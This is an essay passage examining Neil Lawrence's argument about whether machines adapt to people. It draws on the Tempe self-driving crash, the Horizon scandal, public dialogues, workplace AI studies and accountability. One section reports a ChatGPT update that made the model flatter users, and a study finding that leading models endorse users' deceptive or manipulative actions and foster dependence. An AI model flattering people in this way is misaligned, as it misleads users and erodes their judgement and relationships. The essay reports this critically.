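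Lawrence's account of the crash is about uncertainty and does not mention the fallacy, but Vasquez's job as safety driver is a clear case of a person adapting to a machine. Uber's rules required her to hold her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, ready to take over from a car that usually drove itself. People are bad at staying alert in such jobs. The case also shows that putting a human in the loop is not enough. Unlike an admissions panel, which makes its own decisions, Vasquez had to notice when a machine was making a bad one. She took the criminal blame for a system she had not designed.

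### Horizon

In his St Andrews lecture, Lawrence discussed both the fallacy and the Post Office's Horizon software. Horizon reported shortfalls at branches where no money was missing, and the Post Office prosecuted many of the people who ran those branches. In *Scandal at the Post Office*, Marshall (2022) described the result as the most extensive series of miscarriages of justice in recent English history. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal ruled on 42 appeals and quashed 39 convictions.

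Lawrence's slides for engineers, *How Do We Cope with Rapid Change Like AI/ML?*, contrast Horizon with the aircraft tested at Langley Field. A test pilot could feel an aircraft respond, but Horizon's errors were hidden from the people using it. Courts in England and Wales also assume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bentham's Gaze, 2022) explains. Branch managers therefore needed evidence of faults in a system they could not inspect.

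The Horizon scandal shows that an organisation can force people to accept a machine's output as fact even when it is wrong, and that better software would have been only part of the remedy. Horizon did not learn from data, so the scandal is not evidence about AI specifically.

### What the public asked for

In September 2024 Lawrence's university programme, ai@cam, held a public dialogue on AI in public services with the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public. Harris, Kinsella and Mendez-Sayer (2024) reported the results in *AI and the Missions for Government* for Hopkins Van Mil, the research agency that ran the dialogue. Forty people took part in day-long workshops, 21 in Liverpool and 19 in Cambridge. Recruiters chose them to broadly reflect the UK population and include a range of views about AI, and paid each person £180.

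Participants watched introductory videos, then discussed health, education, policing and energy in groups of seven or eight with AI specialists at the tables. They welcomed AI that would relieve nurses, teachers and police officers of paperwork. For decisions, they wanted it to be a "co-pilot" that might analyse a cancer scan or help select police recruits while a person made the final judgement. Harris and colleagues link this wish to accountability as well as judgement. Participants also wanted alternatives for people who did not use digital tools, and independent regulators whose members included the public.

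The dialogue involved only forty people, so it cannot show how common these views are. Nor is it independent support for Lawrence's position, because he co-signed the foreword. It does offer some evidence on whether people believe the fallacy. After a day's discussion, the participants did not assume that AI would adapt to them, and they set conditions for making it do so. The word "co-pilot" also implies that the person is in charge, whereas in Tempe the software drove and the person was the backup.

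Lawrence has used hospitals to show what happens without such conditions. In the Strachey Lecture he said that computers had left nurses with less time for patients because the people who imposed the systems from the centre had not asked nurses what they needed. In a *Financial Times* article summarised in ai@cam's *Neil Lawrence* (2024), he called for policy that responds to public dialogue, with solutions designed with the people who do the work. ai@cam has since held another dialogue, with residents of Cambridgeshire. Its *The next phase of the AI conversation* (2026) reports that residents now asked where AI was the right tool for local government and how it would improve the services they relied on, rather than whether local government should use it.

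## 2025 and 2026: whether language models adapt to people

On 28 May 2025 Lawrence spoke at the bank UBS in Hong Kong about what AI could do for investors. In the abstract of his notes, *Human-Machine Collaboration in the AI Era* (2025), he wrote that "we're entering an era where machines can adapt to us". He opened the notes themselves by repeating, almost word for word, his 2020 warning against expecting AI to adapt to people.

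### The Great Digital Inversion

Lawrence argues that people have always had to translate their requests for computers, by learning programming languages, memorising commands and adapting their thinking to the machine. Large language models now do that translation, because they can take requests in ordinary language. He calls this change the "Great Digital Inversion". His further claim that computers can also adapt to human workflows does not follow, because a model can interpret a request for a report without having any information about who has to approve it.

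His example is a wealth adviser, who now turns what a client has told her into technical queries and then turns the results back into advice. With a conversational system, she could ask for investment options to suit a cautious client who worries about inflation and wants to retire in 15 years. The system would recommend some and explain its reasoning, and she would refine them through dialogue. This would leave her more time for the client.

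The example is imaginary, and it leaves out a drawback of making requests so easy. The adviser has not mentioned the client's mortgage, her other savings or how large a loss she could bear. An old-fashioned form would have required those details before the adviser could continue. A language model will often answer without them, relying on assumptions that the adviser then has to find, so she does less translating but more checking.

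Lawrence does attach conditions. He says firms should start from people's needs and existing ways of working, build systems that explain their conclusions in human terms, and keep people in control of key decisions. He also warns that regulated industries will have to balance automation against human judgement. But if managers must do all this before a system fits its users, people are still doing much of the adapting, as the engineers did at Langley Field.

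### Whether Lawrence changed his mind

The notes look contradictory. Lawrence describes current AI as "merely a form of automated decision making" and calls the promise that it will adapt a fallacy, then says that it can adapt. This is probably in part because he reused old text. Five years after he coined the phrase, he was still writing that he was beginning to think of the trend as a fallacy. He also kept an older passage saying that computers "don't have a complex internal model of who we are", although elsewhere in the notes he says the new systems understand people's preferences and ways of thinking.

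The older passage no longer reflects his view of language models. In December 2025 he was still describing them as human-analogue machines on *Skin in the game*, a podcast from the software investment firm Hg.

Lawrence's 2020 claim included the word "yet", so it allows for some of the change, since language models are a new kind of system. But he also doubted that machines would adapt to people because people can say only a small part of what they think, and new software does not remove that limit.

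He now draws a different conclusion from it. In a podcast interview with Koetsier, in *AGI*, after his book came out, he explained that people make up for their slow speech by relying on a shared culture, which lets a few words convey a great deal. To predict the next word across vast quantities of text, a language model had to develop "some sense of our culture", so people can use some of the same shorthand with it. This argument is better than the one from 2020, which assumed that computers had no model of people because they had never needed one.

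Lawrence could also hold both positions, though he does not say so explicitly. He could think that the technology makes it possible for machines to adapt to people, and that it is a fallacy to expect this to happen without anyone arranging it. A manager who hears the claim in Hong Kong and buys a system without asking how her staff will use it has made the mistake he described in 2020.

### Graphical interfaces

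Engineers fitted machines to people long before language models existed, with designs such as the aircraft control stick and the windows, icons and menus of the graphical interface. Lawrence argues in the Hong Kong notes, however, that graphical interfaces made computers more accessible but still required people to navigate menus, remember commands and organise their work around what the computer could do.

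The point about organising work is fair. Many offices keep a private spreadsheet because the official database has no column for something staff need to record. The point about remembering commands is weaker, since designers introduced menus and icons so that people could recognise commands instead of recalling them.

A language model adjusts to what a person has just asked while that person is using it, whereas Bob Gilruth's specification for the control stick suited a whole class of aircraft and everyone who flew them. Social media feeds also adjust to individuals, but they respond to behaviour instead of stated wishes. Lawrence's phrase "for the first time" is therefore reasonable if it refers to machines adapting to open-ended requests in ordinary language, but too strong if it refers to machines adapting to people in general.

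The usability researcher Jakob Nielsen had made a similar case two years earlier in *AI: First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years* (2023). He argued that users of generative AI state the result they want and leave the steps to the computer, which shifts control of the process from the user to the computer. But he warned that users have to put their wishes into clear prose, and he estimated that about half the population of rich countries might not write well enough to do so. Spoken requests have since made this easier for some people, but users still have to guess what a program can do when it gives them an empty text box instead of a menu.

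### Wording a request

In *Becoming AI*, a Gresham College lecture given six months after the Hong Kong talk, Jones (2025) described people as adapting to AI, rather than AI to people. He thinks people becoming more like machines, "more optimised, machinic, patterned, predictable", may be a greater danger than machines overpowering them. He pointed out that people have adjusted their speech to machines for decades, first by choosing from menus and now by writing prompts. He compared prompting to learning a new administrative language, like the one the Romans brought to the places they conquered.

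Jones's argument relies on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could speak, we would not understand it. Jones reasons that communication requires a shared way of life, so if AI cannot adapt to people, people will have to adapt to AI. Lawrence would question the premise that AI cannot adapt. He agrees that a machine does not share human life, but he thinks it has absorbed enough human culture for conversation to work. Everyday experience mostly supports him, since people get useful answers to badly spelled, half-finished questions that no earlier software could have handled.

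However, there is some evidence that people pick up the machine's language. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analysed about 740,000 hours of speech from some 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and 770,000 podcast episodes. They found that after ChatGPT's release, speakers abruptly increased their use of words that it uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous".

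Some of the speakers may have been reading scripts written with ChatGPT's help, though this is less likely in conversational podcasts. The finding also supports Jones more than it undermines Lawrence. A speaker who says "delve" has been influenced by a machine but did not need the word to get anything done, whereas a railway passenger has to be on the platform on time to catch the train.

### Doing a job

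Lawrence's own habits show that a plain request is often not enough. He told Hg that when he writes software with Cursor, an AI coding tool, he always makes it agree a plan with him first, because otherwise it goes off into "weird sort of fantasies" about what to create. He might well do the same with a human programmer, but he has still learned a routine to work around the machine's weaknesses, as people did with earlier automation.

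*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied how an AI assistant changed the work of 5,172 customer support agents. The assistant suggested replies during live chats, and agents could use or ignore them. The company introduced it gradually, so the study could compare agents who already had it with those who did not. Access raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained most, while the best agents became only slightly faster and their quality fell a little.

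The assistant had learned from the company's past chats, including which replies worked for its best agents. With its help, weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones. It is hard to say who adapted to whom, because the software adapted to the best agents and the other agents then adapted to the software, mostly to their benefit. The data come from 2020 and 2021, and the assistant used an early language model, so the size of the effect may be out of date.

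More capable models can take on whole tasks, which moves the human work from writing to checking. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, made this point when she and Lawrence gave evidence to MPs in April 2026 (transcript, Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). She challenged his remark that anyone can now create software, agreeing that they can but saying "you have to check it every step of the way".

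### Reorganising a workplace

An AI assistant can save an individual time without changing how an organisation works. For *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 7,137 office workers at 66 firms and randomly chose some to receive an AI tool built into the email, writing and meeting software they already used. In the second half of the six-month trial, those who used the tool spent about two hours less on email each week. The researchers detected no change in the number or mix of workers' tasks.

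Microsoft makes the tool and employs most of the researchers, so they had little reason to understate its effects. The trial modestly supports Lawrence's Hong Kong claim, because people did not have to rearrange their existing work to use the tool. But giving it to scattered individuals could hardly have reorganised a department, and six months is a short time to look for such a change.

Lawrence expects much larger changes. In an interview for Phelan's *AI is not our enemy*, published in 2025 for a UBS conference in Hong Kong, he imagined that in 10 or 20 years everyone in a business would be able to steer a computer as precisely as the best software engineers can today. He said a nurse like his wife might spend 30% of her time on data entry, and he wanted nurses to be able to build their own tools for it.

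By April 2026 Lawrence was describing something close to this as already happening. He told the Business and Trade Committee that software used to be so hard to create that companies imposed one version on everyone, and that this model "is dead". He gave the Horizon scandal as an example of what happens when an organisation deploys technology on people without involving them. He also said that an 11-year-old could now direct several AI agents working together.

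His main example was South Cambridgeshire District Council, whose staff had already formed AI clubs. In *AI Policy's Missing Half*, an essay about his evidence, Lawrence (2026) explained that researchers from Liverpool and Cambridge were helping planning officers build tools that the officers design, deploy and maintain themselves. He told the MPs that this cost about £20,000. Four months after the work began, Google announced plans to help with planning across the country, and his Liverpool partners emailed him to ask what that meant for them.

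This is the best example in Lawrence's recent work of a machine adapting to people, because the people who do the job decide what the tool does. But it is a small project with help from two universities, and he gave no figures showing how much time it saved or whether planning decisions improved. The Google announcement is a reason to doubt that the one-size-fits-all model is over, because a council can buy a national product without finding staff to build or maintain its own. Lawrence proposes that the competition regulator use its existing powers to leave room for small suppliers.

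Local tools also bring back the problem of intellectual debt. If one planning officer builds the tool that everyone in the office uses, she becomes the only person who remembers how it works. If every ward in a hospital builds its own data-entry tool, the tools may suit the nurses very well but cause problems when a patient moves between wards. Separate teams at Amazon created this kind of difficulty even though their engineers were professionals. Lawrence acknowledged to the MPs that the new systems are powerful and carry risks, but he did not discuss this one.

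He does expect organisations to change a great deal. In Next Frontier AI's *Neil Lawrence, DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning, University of Cambridge* (May 2026), he said that the way every business and public body works is "already anachronistic". On the Hg podcast he compared adding AI to an existing business with fitting a jet engine to his old MGB sports car: the car would shake itself to pieces. He also recalled that Londoners installed flush toilets before the city had adequate sewers, which contributed to cholera. In this comparison the sewers are a company's data systems, which are often in a worse state than its leaders realise. On this account, staff can speak to the AI as they like, but the organisation has to rebuild itself before the AI is much use.

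### Telling people what they want to hear

Developers want their models to adapt much more closely to individuals. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed ChatGPT to draw on all of a user's past conversations, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he was excited about systems that "get to know you over your life". About two weeks later an update made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. The model had in effect adapted to what people approved of in the moment, because OpenAI, by its own account, had relied too heavily on short-term feedback from users.

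Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of such flattery in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or one more willing to disagree.

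Participants who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The comparison with people may exaggerate the difference, since some of the human judgements came from strangers on Reddit, who are probably blunter than friends. The experiments measured people's intentions just after a conversation, not what they did later.

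Still, the study partly answers Lawrence's question in *The Atomic Human* about how to stop a machine that understands us from manipulating us. Nobody has to intend the manipulation. A company can produce it just by training its models on what users like, and users will reward the company for the result.

Lawrence did not list this danger among the challenges in his Hong Kong notes, although he recommended client-facing tools that provide "personalized guidance". A nervous investor who wants to sell everything after a bad week would probably enjoy a tool that agreed with her, whereas a good adviser might talk her out of it, at the risk of annoying her.

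### Having something to lose

Lawrence has recently argued that people should remain responsible for decisions because they have something to lose. On the Hg podcast he said that people have limited attention and short lives, so committing part of their lives to a cause or a company means something. They can also lose their reputations if they make mistakes. A machine may make a better decision than a person, but it has nothing to lose, so nobody can hold it to account.

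He gave the example of his coding assistant, which used to put "AI Assistants" as the author at the top of the plans they made together. He conceded that it was writing most of the code, but he objected because he was presenting the result to other people and any embarrassing mistake would be his fault. He said this mattered little for most of his research code but a great deal for legal, medical and financial decisions. He thinks European data protection law is right to treat such decisions differently.

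In the interview with Koetsier, Lawrence compared handing difficult judgements to AI with trial by ordeal. Under the Babylonian Code of Hammurabi, some accused people had to jump into the river, and what happened to them there decided the case. He could see why that would appeal to a judge, because the judge could no longer be blamed for a mistake. A modern judge risks her professional reputation if she decides a case corruptly. Lawrence also wants whoever makes such decisions to be able to imagine what it is like to lose a child.

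The argument explains why someone should answer for a decision, but it does not show that the right person will. Lawrence told Hg that a business can protect its owners from the consequences of their actions, so that they make their money and disappear with their reputations intact. Having something to lose is not enough either. Rafaela Vasquez had a lot to lose in Tempe, but her job was to supervise a machine that made it easy to stop paying attention. Similarly, a wealth adviser who had to approve a hundred machine-written recommendations a day could not read them all properly, but her employer could still blame her for the bad ones.
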